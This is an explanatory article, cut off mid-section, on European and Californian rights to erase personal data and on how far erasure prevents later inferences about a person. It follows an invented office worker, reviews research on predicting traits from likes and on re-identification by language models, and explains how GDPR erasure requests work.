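# Legal rights to erase online activity records, and what they leave open to inference

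## What a right to erase is and what it is meant to prevent

A right to erase is a person's legal right to have an organisation delete the information it keeps about them. Europeans usually call it the right to erasure or the right to be forgotten. California has a version aimed at data brokers, which are businesses that sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with. People often use these rights for mundane reasons, such as getting off a marketing list. A less familiar purpose is to prevent inference, which means working out facts about a person that the records do not state, such as their political views or health. Deleting the records is meant to stop anyone from drawing such conclusions from them years later. Whether this works depends on which records are deleted, who else has copies and what other material remains.

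### One week of records

In one week, Hanna, an invented office worker in Utrecht, searches for the causes of a numb hand, comments on films in a forum under a nickname and likes a few pages on a social network. Her phone's weather app reads her location. She buys groceries with a loyalty card and asks a chatbot to help her word a request for unpaid leave. She would consider little of this secret.

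The search company, the forum, the social network, the app maker, the supermarket and the chatbot company each keep their own part. Some also pass data to advertising firms and data brokers, which combine it with data from elsewhere. Companies she never dealt with can also hold data about her. Koops (2011), in *Forgetting Footprints, Shunning Shadows*, pointed out that Facebook collected data on people without an account when they opened a page with a "Like" button, even if they didn't click it. Koops also cited a 2009 estimate that the average Dutch citizen appeared in 250 to 500 databases.

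In European law, personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Hanna's film comments qualify if someone could trace the nickname to her. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is called the controller, and it must answer her erasure request. A friend who shares a photograph of her with a small private circle usually has no such duty, because European data protection law does not cover household activity.

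### Provided, observed and inferred data

Hanna knowingly provided some of her data, such as her posts, her likes and what she typed to the chatbot. Companies observed other data as she used their services, including her movements, browsing and shopping. A company can use either kind to produce inferred data, which is a stored result of inference such as a score, a label or an advertising category. Hanna's might include "likely to change jobs." *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* lists GPS coordinates and purchase history as observed data, and scores for credit risk, suicide risk and future illness as inferred data. It puts data such as credit ratios in a separate class of derived data, but the distinction matters little for erasure because the holder produces both kinds.

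Hanna never typed the label, which a company computed from her posts, and she will probably never see it. Erasing the posts does not by itself erase the label, and erasing only the label achieves little if the company can compute it again from the posts. A request meant to stop the inference therefore has to cover both the posts and the label.

Conversations with chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), are especially open to inference. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that they routinely contain sensitive content that, combined with other disclosures, may reveal things the user does not expect. Text can also reveal a fact without stating it. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five models, personalised with sensitive facts about a user, on routine communication tasks. A recipient who made one guess per reply uncovered a sensitive attribute more often than the replies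 disclosed one outright, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced both outright disclosures and correct guesses, but the recipient could still guess some attributes. A search for explicit mentions of Hanna's health would therefore miss part of what her records reveal.

### Erasure and its weaker substitutes

Erasure means removing personal data from a holder's systems so that the holder can no longer use or restore them. Delisting is much narrower, since it removes a link from search results for a person's name but leaves the page online. That may be enough to stop a curious employer from finding the page, but it does not affect a company that has already copied it.

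A holder may also keep the records and try to remove the link between them and the person. Pseudonymisation replaces names and other identifiers but leaves a way to trace the data back, as when the supermarket replaces Hanna's name with "customer 48213" and keeps the key that matches the two. After anonymisation, nobody who is reasonably likely to try should be able to link the data to a person. Data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so a controller that would rather not delete data has a motive to anonymise it. The EDPB (2026), the joint board of Europe's data protection authorities, reported on an exercise involving 764 controllers and found that some used inefficient anonymisation techniques instead of deleting data.

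If records are weakly anonymised, people can be re-identified, which means that pseudonymous or supposedly anonymous records are linked to a named person or to that person's other accounts. This can take surprisingly few details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, and that four points in space and time single out 95% of the people in mobile phone datasets.

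The legal line between personal and anonymous data also changes over time. *The Trouble with Guarantees* explains that under Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, whether data is anonymous depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" for identification, which depend on the available technology. A dataset that counted as anonymous in 2015 may not count as anonymous now, even if it hasn't changed.

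### Records that reveal more as they age

Long-term inference is inference drawn years after the records were made, often with methods that did not exist then. An old record can become more revealing as more data becomes available to link it to. Suppose Hanna's forum comments from 2016 mention a dog, a small town and a night shift. A stranger reading them then could learn almost nothing about her. Ten years later, she has a public professional profile that lists the same town and an employer that runs night shifts, so someone could try to match the comments to her.

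That kind of matching long required a patient investigator, and few people were worth the effort. Lermen and colleagues measured how far language models have changed this. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the direct identifiers and had an AI agent with web search try to name each person. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. In a separate test, with methods set so that 99% of guesses were correct, an older matching technique linked 0.1% of Hacker News users to the right LinkedIn profile, while a language-model method linked 45.1%.

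These figures are probably too high for the average user. People who link their forum account to their CV make little effort to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They also argue that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would recognise, but at a far lower cost. The lower cost matters most for someone like Hanna, because nobody would have paid an investigator to look into her.

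A more capable AI model can sometimes identify a writer from existing text, without any new records. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the writer Kelsey Piper (2026) described how she tests new AI models by pasting in unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. Earlier models generally guessed wrong. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, then the latest version of Anthropic's model, identified her, even from text she had written in high school. According to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), a friend who repeated the test on another computer got the same result, which makes it unlikely that the model was drawing on hidden account information.

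Piper has published a lot under her own name, so she is easy to identify. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, found that the model could also recognise a lesser-known author, but it needed a long passage to identify another writer and failed on much shorter ones. This evidence is anecdotal, but a model released years after Piper wrote her school-age work could identify her as its author, even though the text had not changed.

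The older worry about digital memory was that one damaging item would stay easy to find. The stock example is a teacher whose career suffers because of an old photograph of her holding a drink. She knows the photograph exists and can say what she wants removed, and hiding it from searches may solve most of her problem. With long-term inference, there may be no such item. Hanna has no reason to complain about any single search or comment, and once someone has drawn the conclusion, deletion can no longer prevent it.

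### Where the idea came from

The case for digital forgetting began with the older worry, but early arguments also hinted at the newer one. In *Useful Void*, the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger (2007) argued that for millennia remembering was hard and forgetting was the default, and that cheap storage, effortless retrieval and global access had reversed this. He feared that people would speak less freely as a result. In a passage quoted in *Teaching Computers How to Forget*, he warned that preserved comments "can easily be combined into a composite picture of ourselves".

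In *Delete* (2009), Mayer-Schönberger proposed making forgetting the default again by giving information expiration dates. Anyone saving a file would also have to set a retention period, the time a holder keeps a record before deleting it. Jean-François Blanchette, reviewing the book, found two arguments in it. The first is that institutions that keep everything gain power over individuals, who respond by censoring themselves. The second is that people who cannot let go of past details find it harder to generalise and to act in the present. Blanchette doubted that digital memory is perfect, because file formats become obsolete and hard drives crash. This objection is fair, but it does less to allay the fear of inference, because inference requires only that some holder still has a readable copy.

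In *The Right to Delete*, a 2010 paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, Chris Conley wrote that even innocuous information can have disturbing consequences when combined. Conley cited student research that predicted people's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends alone. Conley rejected automatic expiry as the main solution because whoever creates a record decides how long it lasts, and has little incentive to choose a short period if the record is about somebody else.

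Conley wanted a right that people exercise manually, modelled on property law so that they would not have to prove harm. It would mainly cover informational records, such as search logs, and exclude expressive works. A holder would have to make a reasonable effort to find the record, and either pass the request on to anyone who had received a copy or tell the requester who the recipients were. Records that a law requires the holder to keep would be exempt. To make this workable, Conley imagined a "deletion manager", a tool that would find the holders and send them standardised requests.

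Conley thought that holders could often keep a record and delete only its link to the person, provided that expected attempts to restore the link would fail. The results of Lermen and colleagues suggest that this condition is now very hard to meet for free text.

Koops identified three meanings that writers had given "the right to be forgotten" by 2011. Most meant that whoever holds personal data should delete it in due time. Others meant a clean slate, under which society does not use outdated negative information against people, as in bankruptcy and juvenile justice law. The third meaning was the freedom to express oneself now without fear of how others might use the words later. Koops thought lawmakers and designers should respect this freedom as a value, but did not think anyone could enforce it as a separate right.

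Koops was sceptical about deletion in due time, because many users would set their expiry dates to "infinity" and controllers could define their purposes so vaguely that the data never stopped being necessary. Worse, expiry dates might work for a person's digital footprints, the data they leave behind, but hardly for their data shadow, the information that others generate about them. Koops also warned that merging large databases could turn anonymous data back into personal data, which gives people a reason to prefer deletion to anonymisation.

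Koops leaned towards the clean slate. An employer, for example, would have to disregard irrelevant online information about an applicant, much as a court disregards inadmissible evidence, and give reasons for the decision. This rule can help even if copies of the information survive. But it works only when there is a decision that somebody can challenge, and Hanna receives no such decision from an advertiser or a stalker who works out that she is ill.

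### The laws, and the path of an erasure

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive let people demand the erasure of data whose processing broke its rules, in particular incomplete or inaccurate data. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Google Spain case that a search engine may have to delist results that appear in a search for a person's name. The current European right to erasure is in Article 17 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, an arrangement similar to Conley's deletion manager.

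Whichever law Hanna uses, she must first choose which data to have erased. If she wants to keep her health private, the searches about her hand are an obvious choice, but her pharmacy purchases may also suggest that she is ill. Then she has to find the controllers and ask them to delete the data. They have to remove copies in backups too, and perhaps the traces in any AI model trained on the data, and somebody has to check that they did. If a controller refuses, she needs an authority or a court that can force it to comply. Even then, someone with a good model may still be able to infer her illness from what is left, such as a friend's post, a broker's old copy, or film comments she forgot writing.

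## How much must be deleted before an inference fails

Hanna can't sensibly choose which records to erase unless she knows how much she must delete before a prediction about her fails. Researchers first measured this between 2015 and 2023, using Facebook likes and statistical models far simpler than today's language models. Hiding a handful of likes usually removed a predicted label, but the label often returned after the person liked more pages. The few tests with language models, from 2025 and 2026, suggest that small deletions work less well against them.

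### From likes to a label

The experiments build on Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They took the likes of 58,466 US volunteers who used a Facebook app called myPersonality, and tried to predict what the same people had put in their profiles or survey answers. Given one gay and one straight man chosen at random, the model ranked the two correctly 88% of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican the figure was 85%. It was only 60% for whether someone's parents had separated before the person turned 21, where guessing would give 50%. (Ranking a pair correctly is easier than being right about one person, so these figures don't mean that the model identified 88% of gay men.)

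Few of the likes that helped the model were obviously related to the trait it predicted. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages such as "Britney Spears", each of which was only moderately informative. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though the two have no obvious connection. A single random like allowed a better guess than chance, and each further like improved the guess by less than the one before.

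The model is linear, which makes the effect of a deletion easy to calculate. Training gives every page a weight, positive if liking the page counts as evidence for the trait and negative if it counts against. A person's score is the sum

s = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

where β is the weight of a page and x is 1 if the person liked it and 0 if not. An advertiser then picks a cut-off, often one that captures the top 5% or 10% of scores, and everyone above it gets the label.

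Suppose such a model gave Hanna the label "likely to change jobs". Its weights are 0.9 for a page about writing CVs, 0.6 for a career coach, 0.4 for an evening language course and −0.2 for her employer's own page, so her score is 1.7. If the cut-off is 1.2, hiding the CV page lowers her score to 0.8 and removes the label, but hiding the language course lowers it only to 1.3, so she keeps the label. Hiding her employer's page would raise her score to 1.9. The weights are invented, but the arithmetic is the same in a real model with tens of thousands of pages.

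### A handful of likes

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) did this calculation for 164,883 US users of the same app. For each of 23 traits, they took the people with the top 10% of scores and removed their likes one at a time, heaviest weight first, until the score fell below the cut-off. They called this "cloaking". The site keeps the like, but the model ignores it.

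On average, a person had to hide about 7.5 likes to avoid a label, or 2 to 3% of the likes on their profile. The average ranged from about 3 for "is lesbian" to almost 14 for "is single". The effect of hiding likes also varied from person to person. Chen and colleagues plotted two men whom the model classified as likely to be gay. Removing fewer than ten likes sharply lowered the predicted probability for one man but hardly changed it for the other.

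The average is low partly because a person only had to leave the top tenth to count as escaping. Someone just below that cut-off still scores higher than almost 90% of users. If the advertiser later targeted the top 20%, that person would get the label again without having liked anything new.

Users still had to hide more likes to avoid an inference than they would if their likes were random. In a fuller working paper under the same title, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015) gave each user a random set of likes, keeping the number of likes per person and the popularity of each page unchanged. With these random likes, users needed to hide fewer than two on average in all but three of the 23 cases. Real people who like one conservative page tend to like others, so more evidence remains after the first few removals.

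That also helps to explain why true labels were harder to escape than false ones. People who had the trait needed to hide 9.9 likes on average, while people the model had labelled wrongly needed to hide 5.6. The gap was widest for religion, where Muslims had to hide about 28 likes to lose the label "is muslim" and non-Muslims about 3. The pattern held for 20 of the 23 traits, with high intelligence among the exceptions. Erasure therefore usually works less well for people who are trying to hide a trait they really have.

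Chen and colleagues then asked whether a company could make it harder for people to block an inference by hiding likes. Their answer in the 2017 journal version was "a definitive yes", because the company only had to change its model. They tried naive Bayes, an old, simple method that treats every like as independent evidence. If Hanna likes five pages about job hunting, naive Bayes counts much the same clue five times, whereas the original method spreads one clue's weight across the five pages. Her score ends up far above the cut-off, so she has to hide many more likes to get below it. The average number of likes a person had to hide rose from 7.5 to about 50, and for "is female" it rose to about 321. (The working paper gives an average of 57, or 15% of a person's likes.) Excluding gender, the switch reduced the model's predictive performance by only about 5%.

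A company could therefore let users hide anything they wanted and still keep most of its labels. This could happen without a bad motive, because companies replace their models for many reasons, and users would have no way of knowing that hiding seven likes was no longer enough.

### New likes bring the label back

Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, tested how long hiding likes protects people who keep liking new pages. They used likes from 220,489 US volunteers in the same project. A person got a label if their score was in the top 5%. The data had no dates, so the researchers simulated the passing of time by setting aside a random half of each person's likes and treating the other half as the current record. After hiding enough likes to remove a label, they gradually added back the half they had set aside,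 as if the person were liking new pages.

For the label "male", only 57.6% of people were still protected after their number of likes grew by 10%, and only 21.5% after it doubled. The results for "republican" were similar, with more than 80% of people getting the label again. These percentages cover only people whom the model would have labelled both before and after the new likes if they had hidden nothing.

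Goethals and colleagues also tried hiding whole groups of related likes. An algorithm sorted the pages into 50 groups based on which ones the same users tended to like. Hiding one page hid every other page in its group, including pages the person liked later. With this method, 86.6% of people were still protected from the label "male" after their record had doubled.

The paper follows one user, called John, whom the model labels a Republican. He has 88 likes at first and 175 later. His scores come from logistic regression, which converts the sum of the weights into a number between 0 and 1 without changing anyone's rank.

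| John's record | Cut-off | Score with nothing hidden | Score with two likes hidden | Score with related groups hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 likes | 0.148 | 0.161 (labelled) | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| 175 likes | 0.194 | 0.260 (labelled) | 0.225 (labelled) | 0.126 |

John's score of 0.161 is at first just above the cut-off for being classified as a Republican. Hiding his likes of "Conservative" and the restaurant chain "Chick-fil-A" lowers it to 0.140, which is below the cut-off. He then likes 87 more pages, including "Sarah Palin" and "Tea Party Patriots". The cut-off rises to 0.194 because everyone else has more likes too, but his score rises to 0.225, so he is classified as a Republican again even though the two original likes are still hidden.

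The algorithm had put "Conservative" in a group of right-wing political pages, and "Chick-fil-A" in a group of mostly Christian pages and musicians. Hiding both groups removes 14 more of John's early likes and lowers his score to 0.120. The model never receives his later like of "Sarah Palin", and his score ends at 0.126, well below the cut-off.

Hiding a few extra likes at the start, to leave a margin, would probably not have given John the same protection. Goethals and colleagues tested this by hiding enough likes to push people out of the top 10%, although the model labelled only the top 5%. It helped at first, but the protection still wore off quickly because the extra hiding did not cover pages people liked later.

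The simulation probably makes future activity look too much like past activity. A random half of John's likes reflects the same tastes as the other half, whereas a real person may lose interest in politics or change sides. On the other hand, ten years of activity could make a record far more than twice as long. The study can't show which effect is larger, and Goethals and colleagues proposed repeating it with dated records.

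They also worried that hiding whole groups would spoil recommendations that people want. To check, they measured how well a model could still predict five broad personality traits, such as extraversion, after a person had hidden likes to avoid a different label. Predictions became somewhat worse, and more so when people hid whole groups, but the loss was usually fairly small. John's recommendations should therefore remain useful, but this is discouraging for anyone who wants to be less readable in general, because a person who hides their politics remains almost as open to other inferences as before.

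### When a language model reads the history

All of these results come from volunteers who used one Facebook app, and from models whose only input was a list of likes. A language model can use any clue in a text, including spelling and tone. It has no published weight for each post, so the method of removing the item with the largest weight first does not apply directly.

The closest recent equivalent is an experiment in *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026). The system uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to read a person's posts one by one and build a map of the jobs, places, family roles and other clues in them. When it guesses a trait, it cites the map entries it used, each of which is linked to a post. This let the researchers delete the cited posts, rebuild the map from the remaining ones and have the system guess again.

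They did this for 30 Reddit users whose age or sex the system had guessed correctly, after filtering out comments that directly stated either. The cited posts typically made up about 3% of a person's history, close to the share of likes in the Facebook experiments. After the researchers deleted these posts, 73.3% of the guesses remained correct, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. For invented users, whose histories were shorter, the figures were 66.4% and 80.9%.

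Deleting the right posts helped, but much less than hiding the right likes had. Part of the drop may be chance. Khan and colleagues started only from correct guesses, so any change in the model's answer between runs could only lower the score, which may be why random deletion seemed to help at all. Chance can also make deletion look less effective, because a model with no evidence about someone's sex will still be right about half the time. With 30 users in each dataset, the exact percentages matter less than the finding that most guesses stayed correct. Khan and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a long history often contains other clues that can replace the deleted ones. They recommend repeated rounds of checking and rewriting, and a stronger model than GPT-4o would probably make more rounds necessary.

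Among the invented users, deleting the cited posts affected guesses about location, birthplace, income and sex more than guesses about education and relationship status. In one case, the system inferred that a user's income was low from posts about budgeting and part-time work, and its guess changed to "medium" once those posts were deleted. Someone in Hanna's position might consider that a success, although she would still have an income label, and a wrong one could cause other problems.

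*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested how little of a person's chat history is enough to infer personal details. Zaman and Garimella collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people stated such things as their age, gender or religion, roughly as a careful user might. They then gave a language model the first 5% of each person's remaining messages, then the first 10%, and so on, and recorded when it reached a correct answer that it did not later change.

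The model needed a median of 5% of a person's history, the smallest amount tested, to infer gender or country. It needed 70% to infer age, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over even from a full history. These medians cover only people for whom the model settled on the right answer. They also partly reflect its tendency to guess "male", which helped it identify men quickly but led it to mistake 165 of the 360 women for men. The filter did not target place names, so some people may have revealed their country by mentioning a city.

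Zaman and Garimella added messages rather than deleting them, but erasing most of a long history also leaves a short one. Their results suggest that this might keep a person's age uncertain, but their country would often remain obvious. A Brazilian who writes in Portuguese, for example, has no particular message to delete, because the language itself is the clue.

Longer histories do make other inferences easier. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, a 2025 experiment, language models guessed people's characteristics from the advertisements those people had been shown, and did markedly better with a whole history than with one browsing session. With whole histories, the best result for party preference was 41.6% correct, far above the simple baselines. This supports deleting part of a record, but Hanna is unlikely to think of the record of advertisements she has been shown. She didn't write or choose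 them, and the selection may already reflect what some company inferred about her.

### From hidden likes to erased records

A legal right to erase would help Hanna less than the experiments helped their users. Chen and colleagues could read the model's weights, so they always removed the most damaging like first. Khan and colleagues had a system that listed the posts it relied on. Hanna has no access to the weights or to such a list, and the pages that reveal the most about her may look as harmless as "Curly Fries". If she deletes the records that merely feel private, her results could be closer to those of random deletion.

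People are poor at spotting the details in a text that reveal personal traits, and at removing them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short invented comments and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer from each. Participants recognised the right trait 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. The researchers then told them the trait and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent a model from inferring it. Only 28% of the rewrites prevented the inference. In one comment, a taxi driver revealed their occupation by mentioning that people respected them more for driving them around. A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still guessed the occupation.

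ChatGPT did better with the same task, succeeding in 50% of cases, so a tool could help a person choose. In a sample that Wang and colleagues examined closely, cutting words worked 63% of the time and rephrasing them 37%. Both rates are too high because the sample was picked to include plenty of successful rewrites, but the difference modestly favors deletion over editing.

The best set of records to delete depends on the model making the inference. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they assumed the model stayed fixed while people hid their likes. If the company trains a new model, the weights change, and so does the list of likes that Hanna should hide. The assumption cannot hold for long-term inference, because nobody can calculate today which 3% of her posts a model from 2036 will rely on. That model may also use other material, such as her friends' profiles.

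Unlike cloaking, erasure removes a like from the company's systems, so later models there can't use it. A cloaked like stays on the company's servers, and friends can still see it. A later model could use it if the company changed its policy or sold the data. Erasing more than the minimum is therefore safer, but Hanna loses those records, which may include posts or contacts she wants to keep.

But erasing old records does not affect new ones. Hiding whole groups of pages protected most people in the experiment by Goethals and colleagues because it also covered pages they had not yet liked. A single erasure request is closer to the weaker method, which left 21.5% of people protected from being labelled "male" after their records had doubled. To match the stronger method, Hanna would have to repeat her request regularly, rely on automatic expiry, or leave the company a standing instruction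 to ignore, for example, everything about health. Such an instruction would itself suggest that she has something to hide about her health.

Chatbot histories are harder to erase because the chatbot's answers repeat and build on what the user said. If Hanna deletes her question about the numb hand, a later reply recommending a different keyboard "for your hand" may remain. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that a faithful deletion must also remove the messages derived from the deleted one, and proposes a system that records which messages depend on which. Without such a system, Hanna would have to search the rest of the conversation for them herself.

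A company may also give its model only selected parts of a long history. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) found, using invented conversations, that 5% of the text, chosen for relevance, could personalise answers as well as the full history. The selection could still include a preference the user had asked the chatbot to forget. Telling a chatbot to forget something is therefore a weak form of cloaking at best, and the paper concludes that the information has to be deleted from the stored history.

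## Making an erasure request under European law

Hanna can't know which of her records a later model will use, but in Europe she can ask a company to erase everything it holds about her. Article 17 of the GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives her this right if her case meets one of six grounds. The company can refuse if one of five exceptions applies. Hanna has a strong claim if the company uses her data for marketing or relies on her consent. Her claim is weaker if the company needs the data for a service she still uses, and she usually has no claim if another law requires the company to keep the data.

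### Asking for a copy first

Before Hanna asks for erasure, she needs to find out what there is to erase. Article 15 lets her ask any controller whether it has data about her and demand a free copy. The controller must also tell her why it uses the data, where the data came from, how long it expects to keep them and who has received them. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a controller must name the actual recipients if the person asks. It may give only categories of recipients if it can't identify them, or if it proves the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

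The copy has to include inferred data. If the supermarket has stored the label "likely to change jobs", an access request may be the only way for Hanna to discover it. However, the copy will not show inferences the company could make but hasn't yet, so finding no labels doesn't mean her purchases are harmless.

The order of the access and erasure requests matters because once a company has erased Hanna's data, it can no longer show them to her, and she may also lose her chance to learn who received them. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists letting people request access before erasure as a good practice of some controllers.

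An access request can also link Hanna's real name to her comments, which she wants to avoid. A controller that reasonably doubts who is asking may demand more information to confirm her identity. Logging in to the film forum may be enough to prove that she wrote the comments. But if she has lost her password, she may have to give the forum her real name, which it didn't have. She also has to write to each controller separately, which could take months if hundreds of them have data about her.

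### The six grounds

A controller must erase personal data if any of the following is true and no exception applies:

- It no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects to the use of the data, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds.
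- The controller has used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
- The controller collected the data when offering an online service to a child, on the basis of consent.

People can still rely on the ground for children after they have grown up. The EDPB describes a Finnish decision in favour of someone who had posted on an internet forum while under age and wanted their personal data removed. This ground is one of the few parts of Article 17 that directly addresses old records, but it doesn't help Hanna, who was an adult when she joined the film forum.

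An outsider will find it harder to judge whether a company still needs data. The answer depends on the retention period, which the company chooses unless a law sets one. The EDPB found that some controllers, especially small ones, had trouble choosing a period. One could not tell which period applied to which use of its data, so it applied the longest to everything. Others had no procedure for deciding whether they still needed the data they were asked to erase, and left the decision to individual employees. Some failed to tell people how long they would keep the data, which makes it difficult for someone like Hanna to argue that the period has ended.

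### How the legal basis decides the outcome

European law requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. Suppose Hanna used her loyalty card to buy a book about job interviews, and the supermarket still has a record of the purchase. Her chances of having the record erased depend on which basis the supermarket relies on.

If Hanna ticked a box agreeing to personalised offers, the supermarket's legal basis for holding the record is consent. She can withdraw her consent at any time without giving a reason. The supermarket then has to erase the record unless it has another legal basis for keeping it.

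If the supermarket uses the record to calculate Hanna's loyalty points, the legal basis is the contract she accepted when she joined the scheme. She can't withdraw from only part of that contract, and the right to object does not cover data held under a contract. She would have to argue that the supermarket no longer needs the record. That argument will probably fail while her points are still valid, but it becomes much stronger once she leaves the scheme.

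The supermarket may instead analyse purchases to plan its stock and rely on its legitimate interest in doing so. Hanna can then object for reasons specific to her situation, for example that her employer is a business partner of the supermarket and might learn that she is looking for another job. The supermarket must erase the record unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her reasons. It could probably plan its stock without knowing who bought the book, so she has a good chance of getting the record erased. If it used the record for direct marketing, she would not need to give reasons.

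The supermarket may use one purchase for all of these purposes, so it might have to remove the book from its marketing database but be allowed to keep it in the record of Hanna's points. This protects her from further marketing based on the purchase, but anyone who later gets the points record, for example in a data breach, can draw the same conclusion from it.

Stricter rules apply to health data, which a company often needs explicit consent to use. In 2024, the Court of Justice applied these rules to customers' online orders of pharmacy-only medicines, even when no prescription is needed. A seller that kept such orders for marketing without valid consent would be using them unlawfully, which is a ground for erasure.

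Hanna needs to know the legal basis to plan her request around it. Companies have to tell people what it is, but thirteen of the authorities in the EDPB survey found that some controllers gave too little information about the right to erasure. Some did not explain the conditions for using it or where to send a request.

### Deadlines and closed accounts

The company must answer within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many requests, but it must tell Hanna about the delay and the reason within the first month. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell her that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. The EDPB found that some controllers extended the deadline without telling people, and others refused without giving a reason.

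Closing an account is separate from erasing its data. When Hanna closes her forum account, her profile may disappear while the forum keeps her email address and login history. Her film comments may stay online under the name "deleted user". The EDPB found that some controllers thought letting people delete a profile or an app satisfied an erasure request, even though they kept the account in their internal systems.

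The remaining comments can still be personal data if someone can trace them to Hanna, and the experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that tracing them has become much easier. She should therefore ask explicitly for the erasure of all her personal data, including the comments. She should also mention emails, because one controller in the survey believed that a request did not cover them.

### Records that a company may keep

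Article 17 lets a controller refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, for archives, research or statistics, or for legal claims. Because of the phrase "to the extent", a company can't use a good reason for keeping one record to justify keeping the whole file.

Tax law is a common reason for refusal. Dutch businesses generally have to keep their financial records for seven years, so a web shop may keep Hanna's invoice after erasing her browsing history and the label it computed from that history. Banks have to keep identification and transaction records for several years after a customer leaves, to help the authorities trace money laundering. A company can refuse on this ground only if a law requires it to keep the data. In a case the EDPB describes, Malta's authority ordered a vehicle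 insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy, because no law required the insurer to keep them.

The exception for legal claims lets a company keep evidence it needs to sue or defend itself. If Hanna is disputing a bill, the shop can keep the order and the correspondence about it. Keeping ten years of her browsing history in case she sued one day would be much harder to justify.

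A controller can refuse erasure on research or archiving grounds only if erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one person from a dataset as large as the one Kosinski and colleagues used would hardly change the results. A historical archive has a better argument, since a gap in a parish register or a ministry's files may be impossible to fill.

The exception for freedom of expression mostly protects publishers. The EDPB found that some online newspapers refused to remove names and photographs but did not document how they had weighed the person's interests against the public's. Hungary's data protection authority, however, ordered the erasure of a video of an altercation, even though the complainant was a public figure, because it found that the video did not contribute to public debate.

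Police records are largely outside the GDPR. A separate EU directive gives people a right to have them erased, but the police may keep data they need as evidence and may sometimes withhold information about what they have. In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled against a Bulgarian system under which the police kept the fingerprints, photographs and DNA of convicted people until they died. It held that the police must periodically review whether they still need such data, and must erase any they no longer need. National security is outside EU law, so national rules govern an intelligence service's files. If a company has already given Hanna's messages to the police or to an intelligence service, a request to the company will not remove the copy it gave them.

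More than a dozen authorities reported problems with the exceptions, according to the EDPB. Some controllers applied them automatically, without looking at the individual case. Others refused requests by citing a "legitimate interest", which is a legal basis for using data and not one of the five exceptions. A person can object to the use of their data on that basis.

A controller that has to keep a record can often restrict its use, for example by moving it to a system that most employees can't open. This reduces the risk of inference for now, but the record still exists, and a later policy change, breach or court order could make it available again.

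### Copies that have already spread

Other companies may have copies of Hanna's data by the time she sends her request. When the controller erases the data, Article 19 requires it to tell every company it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Hanna asks, it must also tell her which companies those are. If the controller has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, considering the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers using the data that she wants them to remove any links and copies.

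The Court of Justice applied these duties in October 2022 in a case about Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company that published telephone directories. A customer of another company, Telenet, asked Proximus to leave his contact details out, and Proximus did so. Soon afterwards, Telenet sent a routine update that did not mark his details as confidential, and Proximus's system automatically put them back in the directories.

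The court treated his wish to leave the directories as a request for erasure. The companies that published his details all relied on the consent he had given to one of them, so he could withdraw it by contacting any one of them. That company then had to inform the others, including Telenet, which had supplied the details, and the directory publishers that had received them from Proximus. The court also held that an authority may require a company like Proximus to take reasonable steps to inform search engines about the request.

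This is a big help to someone who doesn't know who has copies. Hanna's letter to one company could lead others to delete her data too. But the company only has to inform the others, and each recipient may have its own legal basis or exception for keeping the data. The company also can't notify a stranger who copied a public page without its knowledge. The man's details returned only weeks after Proximus had removed them, so Hanna would be wise to check again after the next update.

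### When an old record becomes unlawful

The court's December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, concerned how long the agency could keep insolvency records. German courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency, and the public insolvency register showed this for six months. SCHUFA copied the information, kept it for three years under an industry code of conduct, and used it to assess creditworthiness.

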